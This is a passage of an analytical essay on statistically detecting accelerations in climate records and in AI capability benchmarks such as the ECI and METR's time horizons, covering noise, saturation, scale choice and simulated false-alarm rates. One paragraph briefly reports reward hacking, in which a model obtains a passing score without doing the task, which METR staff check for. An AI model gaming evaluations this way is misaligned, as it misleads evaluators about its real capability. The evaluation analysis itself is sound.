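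If the correction left 0.05°C of El Niño warmth in both 2023 and 2024, a rough calculation suggests that a bent line would overstate the warming rate since 2014 by about 0.03°C a decade. That is small compared with a rise of nearly 0.2°C, so it could not explain the surge, though it would make the p-values less extreme.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf's bent line gives a recent warming rate of about 0.35°C a decade, but their smooth curve gives 0.25 to 0.29°C. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, quoted in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), doubts that the human-caused rate is as high as 0.35°C and prefers 0.27°C. Claudie Beaulieu found the agreement among the records reassuring but warned that the acceleration "may prove temporary". The climate scientist Michael Mann rejects the claim that warming has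 accelerated over the past ten years and attributes the recent heat spikes to El Niño.

Evidence beyond the temperature tests makes a real acceleration more likely. The ocean has been gaining heat faster, and the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it emits has widened. Cleaner air is a plausible cause, because it contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight. Climate models had also predicted faster warming at about this time. In the simulations Lenssen examined, the average trend rose from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, although the ranges for the two periods overlapped.

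Foster and Rahmstorf describe a 2022 study by Mark Richardson, who found a statistically significant acceleration in most adjusted records to 2020. He judged the standard error estimates too small, because climate models showed larger natural swings, and expected robust detection from around 2026. Foster and Rahmstorf's new result came when Richardson expected, but they did not use his wider error estimates, so it does not fully meet the standard behind his forecast.

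### How long sea level takes

Sea level rises by a few millimetres a year, but winds and currents can shift the annual average at a single harbour by more than that. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014) asked in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise* how soon an acceleration would be detectable. They used ten tide-gauge records, the average of those ten, and a reconstruction of global sea level. They extended each record to 2100 along four paths, ending in a rise of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres, and added 10,000 versions of random noise to each path.

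Individual tide gauges with less than about 130 years of data rarely showed a significant acceleration in sea-level rise. The acceleration would become consistently detectable at single gauges only in the 2030s on the two lower sea-level paths, and in the 2020s on the two higher ones. Using records from which other researchers had removed the effects of wind, air pressure and climate cycles made it detectable up to 20 years earlier.

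Haigh and colleagues also tested a popular method that compares the latest slope with every earlier slope over a window of the same length. With 10-year windows, a sea-level rise of half a metre by 2100 would not produce a clearly unprecedented rate in any of the 12 records before the end of the century. With 40-year windows, the global record would show such a rate by the early 2020s. A 40-year slope responds more slowly to a change than a 10-year slope, but with independent noise its standard error is an eighth as large, which more than makes up for the slower response.

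In the simulations, even the high paths of sea-level rise would not yet have produced a detectable acceleration. This undermined some researchers' argument that the acceleration would already be obvious if seas were on a high path. Failing to detect an acceleration is evidence against it only if the test would probably have detected a real one by then.

Satellites could detect acceleration sooner than tide gauges because they measure almost the whole ocean, so local swings largely cancel out. *Climate-change–driven accelerated sea-level rise detected in the altimeter era* (Nerem, Beckley and colleagues, 2018) fitted a smooth curve to 25 years of satellite data, which avoids searching for a break date. Before corrections, the estimated acceleration was 0.097 mm/year². The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had lowered the sea just before the record began, and the sea's recovery hid part of the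 acceleration. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 0.117. Removing El Niño and related Pacific swings then lowered it to 0.084.

Unlike Foster and Rahmstorf, Nerem and colleagues included the uncertainty of these corrections in the final error. The individual errors were 0.010 for Pinatubo, 0.010 for El Niño, 0.011 for instrument drift and 0.017 for slow natural swings. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.025, which puts the acceleration more than three standard errors above zero. As a check, they added up separate estimates for melting ice and warming water and got an acceleration of 0.074, although those estimates covered different periods.

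Later data also show that sea-level rise has sped up. *The rate of global sea level rise doubled* (Hamlington, Bellas-Manley and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the rate rose from about 2.1 mm a year in 1993 to 4.5 mm a year in 2023, an average acceleration of 0.08 mm/year². According to *Sea level rise is accelerating, scientists confirm* (Eos, 2026), researchers have also largely closed a long-standing gap between the measured rise since 1960 and the total explained by its known causes.

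It is easier to show that sea-level rise has sped up than to show whether it did so gradually or abruptly. *Abrupt trend change in global mean sea level and its components* (Leclercq, Oelsmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sharp bend around the end of 2011, with the rate rising from 2.9 to 4.1 mm a year, fits the satellite record better than a smooth curve. The bend's AIC is better by 72 points if monthly readings are treated as independent, but by only 1.3 points if the noise is modelled as AR(1), where each month's error depends partly on the previous month's.

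Leclercq and colleagues searched for the date of the bend but did not count it as a fitted quantity. With the usual 2-point penalty for the date, the smooth curve would score slightly better than the bend. With annual averages, the bend still scores about 6 points better after that correction, so the question remains unsettled. Leclercq and colleagues think natural variability was probably the main cause, in which case the faster rise may not last. It took 13 more years of data to describe the faster rise even this well.

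### Applying the methods to AI benchmarks

AI progress has a much larger trend relative to its noise than the climate does, which makes it much easier to monitor in that respect. The temperature trend moves by about a fifth of a standard deviation of its noise each year. The ECI trend moves by 15.5 points a year against noise of about 3 points, or about five standard deviations. That is why the waits calculated earlier for AI were months, while those for climate are decades.

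AI analysts could use the climate noise models directly. The simulation test described earlier would only need artificial series in which part of each record's deviation carries over to the next. With 17 records, the size of that carry-over, φ, would be uncertain, so a careful analyst would try several values and treat an acceleration as not yet established if it disappears at a plausible one.

They could also say beforehand how large a change a test can detect. By the earlier estimate, a doubling of the ECI's slope would take about 10 months to confirm with a separate line, so a company that suspected a doubling in January and found nothing significant in May would have learned very little. Publishing the smallest detectable change with every "no acceleration" result would make that clear.

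Climate scientists' method of subtracting known noise is harder to apply to AI benchmarks. El Niño suits this method because scientists measure it separately and can estimate its effect from many past episodes. Reasoning models arrived only once, so analysts have no earlier episodes to estimate from. Subtracting the effect of reasoning models would also remove part of the acceleration that analysts want to find, much as subtracting the effect of greenhouse gases would remove global warming.

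Testing conditions are a better candidate for adjustment. If one developer lets its model work longer on each question than another does, an evaluator can run both models at the same setting, or run one model at several settings to measure the effect. Climate scientists cannot measure El Niño's effect this way, because they cannot rerun 1998 without it. The adjustment would still need its own error estimate, as in the satellite study.

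Climate scientists also measure sea level in a physical unit, the millimetre, which was the same in 1993 as in 2023, whereas a point on a capability index has no such fixed meaning. Their instruments can still drift, however. Leclercq and colleagues report that possible drift in the first satellite, which remains unresolved, could lower the estimated slope before 2012 from 2.9 to 2.65 mm a year, which would raise the slope ratio from 1.4 to about 1.5. Scientists can measure such drift because successive satellites mostly overlapped and tide gauges provide a separate check.

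Climate scientists measure temperature, ocean heat and sea level with different instruments, so an error in one doesn't necessarily affect the others. But the ECI and METR's time horizon measure many of the same AI models, so one unusually good model can raise both.

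## How measurement noise and saturation distort capability trends

The ECI and the time horizon include many of the same models, and both turn test results into a capability number by fitting an S-shaped curve. The estimate is precise where the curve is steep, because a small gain in capability changes the score a lot. It is less precise where the curve is flat, because very different models get almost the same score. The newest models, which matter most for detecting an acceleration, are often on the flat part.

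### How the ECI turns scores into capability

Ho and colleagues predict a model's score on a benchmark with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The table is for an invented benchmark with 200 questions, a difficulty of 140 ECI points and an α of 0.1. The last column gives the standard error in C that comes from the limited number of questions alone.

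| Capability C | Score | Gain in score from one more point of C | Standard error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5% | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 |
| 140 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 88% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 170 | 95% | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 180 | 98% | 0.2 | 5.3 |

One lucky answer adds half a percentage point to the score, which looks like a gain of almost three capability points at a capability of 180, but only a fifth of a point at 140.

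Few benchmarks stay on the steep part of the curve for more than a year or two, so the ECI relies on models that have scores on both older and newer benchmarks. Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, A and B, and A has a difficulty of 120. An old model that scores 50% on A has a capability of 120, and a later model that scores 88% on A has a capability of 140. If the later model scores 12% on B, then B has a difficulty of 160. A new model that scores 50% on B therefore has a capability of 160, 40 points above the old model, even though the old and new models have no benchmark in common.

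Errors in the linking model's scores carry over to other models' capability estimates. If luck had raised its score on A to 91%, the estimates of B's difficulty and of the capability of every model tested only on B would be 3 points higher. On a chart, that would look like a jump in progress. These errors shrink when many models have taken both benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

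### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t),

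where p is the probability of success and t is the task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, t = 2^(a/b).

For example, if a model has a horizon of 2 hours and b is 0.5, it succeeds on 62% of one-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 18 minutes or less.

Running each task six times gives less information than it seems to, because a model's runs on the same task usually have the same outcome. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs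 were independent. Adding runs therefore helps much less than adding tasks would. The suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, and tasks in the same family tend to be hard for the same models.

### How wide the intervals are

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme), which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

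METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a time horizon interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. About two-thirds of that interval, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 16 hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the models have nearly saturated it. Human times for the long tasks are also more often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lack a usable human measurement and rely on an expert's estimate.

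*How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time. If an estimate used only those 14 tasks, with b at 0.5, eight successes instead of seven would lengthen the horizon by about half, and nine would more than double it. The real fit uses every task, so the effect is smaller, but a few long tasks still have a lot of influence.

The ECI draws on more benchmarks and has narrower intervals relative to its trend. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is a little over six points wide, or about five months of progress at 15.5 points a year. The estimates are worse at both ends of the series. New benchmarks have few good scores, so their difficulty is hard to estimate. The oldest models have scores on few benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues, quoted by Lewis, call their estimates for some earlier models "especially unreliable".

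Ho and colleagues extended each model's original ECI error bar to the point where changing that model's estimated capability made the overall fit 5% worse. The bars show how tightly the data constrain each estimate, but they do not give the probability that the true value lies inside the bar.

A trend can be fairly certain even when each model's interval is wide, because all the models take the same tasks. If every human time were too short by a factor of two, every horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the slope on a logarithmic scale would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed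 by less than 10% in every version.

If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the estimated growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Detection takes longer when errors differ from model to model. If those errors were independent and as large as those for Opus 4.6, the earlier formula for the wait gives about 14 months to confirm that growth had sped up from three doublings a year to six. If each model's interval spanned only a factor of 2.3, it would take about seven months.

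### Tools, spending and tuning

The published intervals mostly reflect uncertainty from the limited number of tasks. They don't cover changes in how developers and evaluators run the tests, which can alter the trend.

Evaluators usually run agentic tests with the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for not testing them. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it considers when preparing an evaluation. Evaluators who keep the same scaffold miss gains that users already have, but if they switch to a better one, several months of gains can appear in a single release.

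The ECI also combines scores obtained with different scaffolds. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but takes other scores from outside sources, which may have tested different models in different ways.

Developers can also raise scores by letting a model work longer on each question. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 on their original scale with up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, and the later Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 with up to 16,000. The gap is only about one point on the current ECI scale, but Opus 4 had a quarter of the reasoning allowance, so the comparison probably understates how much the model itself had improved.

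If spending per question grows at a steady rate, it can add a steady amount to the trend. A sudden rise in spending can make the trend steeper for a while, even if the underlying models improve no faster. The extra capability is real for anyone who can pay for it and matters for safety, but the faster pace lasts only while spending keeps growing.

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. The risk grows as a public benchmark ages and people discuss its questions online. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. Its staff also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

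Tuning is harder to rule out, because it can be ordinary product development. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks in the important range involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI has openly targeted in its Codex models. Training on similar tasks would raise the time horizon even if nobody intended it to. The gain would be real on those tasks, but it would be weak evidence of progress on other work.

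Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialisation. Given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

A useful check would be to compare benchmarks that developers report in their announcements with those they leave out. If the trend steepened only on the reported ones, tuning would be a more likely explanation than a general acceleration.

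### How saturation can hide an acceleration

If 5% of the questions on the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 have wrong answers in the answer key, no model can score above 95%. In the table, the pace of progress doubles after year 1, but the analyst doesn't know about these errors and assumes a maximum score of 100%.

| Year | True capability | Score | Capability the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
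| 0 | 150 | 69.5% | 148 |
| 1 | 160 | 83.7% | 156 |
| 2 | 180 | 93.3% | 166 |
| 3 | 200 | 94.8% | 169 |

The true gains are 10, 20 and 20 points, while the inferred gains are 8, 10 and 3, so a real doubling in pace looks like a slowdown. According to Lewis, Epoch AI adjusts for known floors and ceilings, which removes this bias when the ceiling is correct. The adjustment cannot restore the lost precision, because between years 2 and 3 the model gains 20 points of capability but answers only three more of the 200 questions correctly.

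Scores now move through a benchmark's useful range very quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that MMLU, a general-knowledge test once used as the standard comparison between models, has saturated. One of its creators helped write a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on it was 13.4% at its release in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, saturated even faster. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

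If the log odds of success on Tier 4 rose steadily over those 14 months, the best score was between 10% and 90% for only about nine of them. Confirming a doubling of the ECI's slope takes about 10 months by the earlier estimate. A single hard benchmark can therefore saturate before anyone can tell from it whether progress sped up. An index such as the ECI can keep tracking progress, but only if new benchmarks are added in time and enough models are tested on both the old and the new ones.

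METR had the same problem in 2026. A model series whose horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months passes METR's 16-hour limit in less than two months. An acceleration that began after Opus 4.6 would have occurred almost entirely in the range the suite could not measure well.

Near that limit, better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. Lewis reports that if you edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25%. The added successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

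### How a trend can speed up when progress has not

A change in the mix of tests can make an index rise faster even if every skill keeps improving at its old rate. Suppose reasoning improves by 20 points a year and general knowledge by 8. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 11 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that share to three-quarters, the index rises by 17 points a year, about 1.5 times as fast.

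Lewis suspects that something like this happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. They also discriminate more sharply, meaning their scores rise over a narrower range of capability. In Lewis's analysis, α averages about 1.5 times as high for benchmarks released since the start of 2024 as for older ones, or about twice as high without the fit's penalty on extreme values.

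This evidence fits other explanations too. The new benchmarks may really be sharper, and the fit may have correctly accounted for that, as its equation is meant to do. Very easy and very hard benchmarks can also get a low α because most models score near the top or the bottom. Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive".

The time horizon also combines tasks of very different lengths. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project consists of ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the project from 35% to 60%. The same improvement therefore raises scores much more on long tasks than on short ones. Lewis finds that METR's total scores begin to rise faster at about the point where models have finished the short tasks, and argues that the ECI and the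 time horizon may share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

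Suppose capability grows steadily, but each doubling of task length adds only a quarter as much difficulty inside that range as outside it. The true horizon would double four times as fast while models passed through the range, then return to its old pace. An analyst would see an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though models improved at a constant rate.

METR's published trend seems to have avoided most of this effect, partly by luck. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI system's ability without converting it into human time. When they rescaled those abilities for comparison, the values almost matched METR's horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons were. METR's straight-line fit may therefore be a good measure of ability but a less accurate measure of the task lengths that models can handle. An ability measure is probably more useful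 for detecting a change of pace.

New versions of a measure can cause smaller distortions. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 previously measured models. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major scaffold changes, or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. If such a revision raised only the newest models' horizons by 20%, it would add about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at the recent pace. That is too little to look like a lasting acceleration, but it could easily push a test over its alarm threshold if it was already close.

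As a precaution, an organisation that monitors the trend can keep every published version of the data, to tell whether an alarm came from a new model or from revised estimates for old ones. It can also refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before the suspected acceleration. Lewis considered refitting on earlier or later subsets but did not, because with so little data a real change might disappear as well.

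### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's response to these limits. It supplements the time horizon with a new index, the MCI, and includes robustness checks. It also describes how METR estimates task difficulty and diagnoses problems with the time-horizon fit.

METR's updated task suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

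Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, and 20 such tasks would take about four years of full-time work. Estimating task times is much cheaper, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend.

Open-ended work has no automatic check. A program can test whether code runs, but somebody has to judge whether a research idea is good, and that judgment may take a long time to confirm. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

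A score of zero puts the evaluation-design task on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. Models could be getting better at designing evaluations, but the score would stay at zero until they produced one that METR's staff would use. So the task reveals a real weakness in current models but cannot yet show how fast that weakness is shrinking. Partial credit or easier versions of the task would make any improvement visible earlier.

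An index that does not depend on human times could include tasks that people cannot realistically complete for a test. Nguyen and Fithian observe that not relying on human times allows the ECI to combine many benchmarks but makes its numbers harder to interpret.

### Whether equal gains on a scale mean equal progress

Even perfect data wouldn't answer Lewis's objection that no capability scale has equal intervals. The ECI's intervals come from its S-shaped logistic curve, which counts going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. Other curves fit almost as well. In a comparison Lewis cites, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explained the scores about as well as the logistic curve did.

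If each benchmark can have a rising curve of its own shape, the data can still rank the AI models but can't determine the distances between them. A stricter statistical model, with the same α for every benchmark, gives better-defined distances. But these are distances in the odds of answering test questions correctly, and Lewis doubts that those odds are proportional to capability in any wider sense.

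Human time is a constant unit, but equal increases in a model's time horizon probably don't represent equal gains in capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress in the two and a half months between the releases, which is impressive but believable. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, which would make the logarithm the more natural choice.

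A smooth change of scale cannot remove a sharp bend. A large change of slope also remains visible when analysts have to average over several years. Suppose an index reads 130, 140, 150, 170 and 190 in successive years, so that its slope doubles after the third reading. The acceleration remains whether analysts take logarithms, which reduces the slope ratio from 2 to about 1.7, or square the readings, which increases it to about 2.4.

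This reply assumes that the scales are smooth. Lewis claims more specifically that the ECI and the time horizon each have a kink where one kind of test replaces another. A kink in the scale can turn steady progress into a sharp bend, and taking logarithms or squaring will not remove it. It is therefore useful to compare these scales with measures that do not change tests at the same point, such as a single benchmark that was already on the steep part of its curve before the suspected change and stayed there afterwards. Epoch AI compared several measures for this purpose, but agreement among them is weaker evidence if the measures added similar tests at about the same time.

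Correlations between measures are also some evidence that the scales reflect more than how they were built. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula for converting the ECI into a time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures and kept the rest for validation. The ECI explained 85% of the variation in time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Any two measures that rise over the years will correlate, which makes this result less impressive. It shows that the ECI and the time horizon mostly rank models the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that their trends would change slope at the same time.

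Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model is in units people already care about, and a rise in unemployment is easier to interpret than an ECI of 300. But economic measures depend on much more than capability, including prices, competition and how quickly firms change their working habits. Lewis notes that as time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Economic data can help confirm that an acceleration matters, but will probably arrive too late to give the first warning.

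## Simulated accelerations: detection delay and false alarms

AI progress has only one history, so we can't measure from it how often a detection method misses accelerations or reports false ones. Simulations can provide many histories in which the timing of any acceleration is known. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated histories. It detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none.

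### The simulated world

The example in their appendix simulates 600 AI models released at random dates between 2020 and 2030, about 60 a year. The underlying capability trend rises at a steady pace, modelled on the 0.55 units a year that real frontier models had gained on the index's original scale, until the pace doubles at the start of 2027. Each model's capability also includes a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 units.

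Ho and colleagues also simulated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace after 2027. They tested each model on a random quarter of them, using the S-shaped curve behind the ECI to calculate scores from capability and difficulty. They discarded any score below 5% or above 95%.

The detection method uses only benchmark scores to estimate every model's capability. It then fits a line with one bend to the frontier models and raises an alarm if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeds a threshold. The researchers used a threshold of 2 on real data but do not state the one they used in the simulations. Estimating capability first matters because benchmarks of similar difficulty can saturate in quick succession even when progress has not sped up.

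| Simulated setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace doubles for all models, baseline noise | Alarm within 2–3 months |
| Noise rises from 0.5 to 4 times baseline | Delay 4.1 times as long on average |
| All models accelerate, instead of a quarter of them | Detection 27% faster |
| Pace rises fourfold, instead of twofold or eightfold | Detection only slightly faster |
| No acceleration | False alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% |

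Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the two-to-three-month figure without the false-alarm rate. The paper says that the false-alarm rate varied with the noise and the length of the observation window, but the appendix it cites for details doesn't contain them. The appendix also lists settings that differ from those in the main text, such as accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times. It is therefore hard to tell which conditions produced 14% and which produced 54%.

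### Checking the delays against theory

The formula derived earlier has the delay growing with the two-thirds power of the noise. An eightfold rise in noise should therefore multiply the delay by 8^(2/3), or 4, and in the simulation it multiplied the delay by 4.1. The match is partly luck, because more noise also means fewer records, which the formula leaves out.

The share of models that accelerate also seems to have about the expected effect. If only a quarter of them accelerate, the new trend gets about a quarter as many data points, which should multiply the delay by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Detection should therefore be 37% faster when all models accelerate than when a quarter do, and in the simulation it was 27% faster.

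Even the two-to-three-month delay is plausible for these simulated data. With 60 models a year and an error of 0.05 units, a rough calculation gives about 15 records a year. If the trend line must be continuous at the break, the formula then gives a delay of 2.6 months for detecting a doubling in the rate of progress, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

The size of the acceleration affects the detection delay less than expected. A fourfold pace adds three times as much to the slope as a doubling, so the delay should be about half as long. An eightfold pace should make it almost three-quarters shorter than a doubling does. Ho and colleagues call their result surprising but do not explain it.

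The alarm rule may explain part of it. The next table shows how often the estimated new slope would be more than twice the old one, assuming the break date is known and the old slope is known to be 0.55. It uses the joined-line formula with 15 records a year. The first month's figures are very rough because that month has only about one record.

| Time since the possible break | Standard error of the new slope | Alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if the pace doubled | Alarm if it rose fourfold |
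|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.93 | 28% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 months | 0.33 | 5% | 50% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 0.18 | 0.1% | 50% | over 99% |

If the true ratio and the threshold are both 2, the estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, however much data arrives. The alarm goes off when noise pushes the estimate above the threshold, which can happen in the first few weeks. A doubling could therefore seem almost as quick to detect as a fourfold rise.

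An eightfold rise may have a separate problem, because capability would grow by 4.4 units a year while benchmark difficulty grew by 0.55, so more and more scores would pass 95% and drop out of the data. Both explanations are guesses, but anyone could test them by rerunning the published code with different thresholds.

### Where the false alarms come from

The same table suggests why false alarms were so common. The rule would almost never raise one if the date of the slope change were fixed at three months back. But the method chooses the date that fits best, which can leave only a month of data after it. The standard error of the new slope is then larger than the old slope, so the ratio can easily exceed 2 by chance, and the rule doesn't adjust for how much data the ratio is based on.

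A test that divides the change in slope by its standard error would avoid this. The analyst could set the cut-off by simulating series without an acceleration, as the climate researchers did. Allowing for the search over dates would lengthen the theoretical delay on these simulated data only from 2.6 months to about 3. So most of the false alarms probably come from the ratio rule, and a better rule would remove many of them with little added delay. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing.

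### How realistic the invented data are

Even with a better rule, a detection delay of two to three months would not be realistic for actual AI models. The simulated error of 0.05 units is about one month of progress, so nearly every simulated model is close to the frontier when it is released. Real developers also release many small, cheap models far behind the frontier, so records come only about four times a year. That is why the earlier estimate for detecting a doubling in the real series was 7 to 10 months.

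The normal distribution is a doubtful choice too. One test of the real errors did not reject it, but three others did. Ho and colleagues consider this unimportant because they are mainly interested in the frontier. I think it matters more at the frontier, because records come from the upper tail of the errors. If exceptionally good models are more common than a normal distribution implies, they will produce more apparent bends.

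A single sharp break is the easiest kind of acceleration to detect. If the slope instead rises steadily over a year until it has doubled, the gap to the old trend takes almost eight months to reach the size that a sudden doubling produces in two and a half. Detection would come somewhat before the eighth month, because more records would have arrived by then, but still much later than in the simulation.

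The simulation uses the same S-shaped curve to create the scores and to analyse them, so it cannot show what happens when the curve is wrong, when answer keys contain errors, or when developers tune their models to particular tests. The printed formula for capability also leaves out the random error after the break. This would make detection easier, but the omission may be only a misprint.

### Other detectors for AI trends

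A few months before Ho and colleagues, *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) simulated a detector that looks for a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is increasing. It caught 95% of simulated "jolts" with a 5% false-alarm rate at low noise, and 85% with a 15% rate at high noise. These figures look much better than 38%, but the paper gives little detail about how many points each series had or how large the jolts were.

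The criterion also has a basic problem, which is that ordinary exponential growth meets it. The third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive, so a time horizon that doubled at a steady rate would count as a jolt on the raw scale. But a sharp bend between two straight lines has a third derivative of zero on both sides.

Anterola and colleagues propose a much stricter rule for AI safety thresholds. They compare a developer's newest frontier model with one released at least three months earlier, and the threshold is crossed if the pace of improvement between them is at least five times the baseline. They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the ECI. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. This pace of 43.6 points a year was 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4, too low to trigger an alarm.

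The proposal gives no false-alarm rate, but one can be estimated. If each score has an error of about 3 points, as in Epoch AI's frontier series, the pace between two models released three months apart has a standard error of about 17 points a year. The threshold is 82 points a year, so false alarms would be extremely rare. But the rule would detect a true doubling of the pace only about once in 500 comparisons. Anterola and colleagues show that a doubled pace for a year adds as much extra capability as a fivefold pace for three months. Only the fivefold pace has much chance of triggering their rule.

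In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI judged bent lines and other curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the following months, then added one data point and repeated. A curve whose bend exists only by chance should forecast badly. But the main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead, which makes the method better suited to confirming an acceleration than to detecting one early.

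Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped individual data points, though it acknowledges that this is not a formal statistical test. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, similarly removes a random 20% of METR's models thousands of times and counts how often BIC prefers a bent line. These checks show whether a bend depends on a few models, but they don't give a false-alarm rate, because every subset contains most of the same lucky and unlucky results.

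*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, treats progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. It asks how early an observer could distinguish an acceleration from steady exponential growth. Better benchmarks cannot remove the randomness in timing. If major improvements arrive four times a year on average and the rate doubles to eight, the evidence would take almost two years on average to favour the new rate by 20 to 1, even if each improvement were measured perfectly. If progress instead consists of 50 small improvements a year, the evidence for a doubling would reach the same odds in about two months.

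### What an alarm is worth

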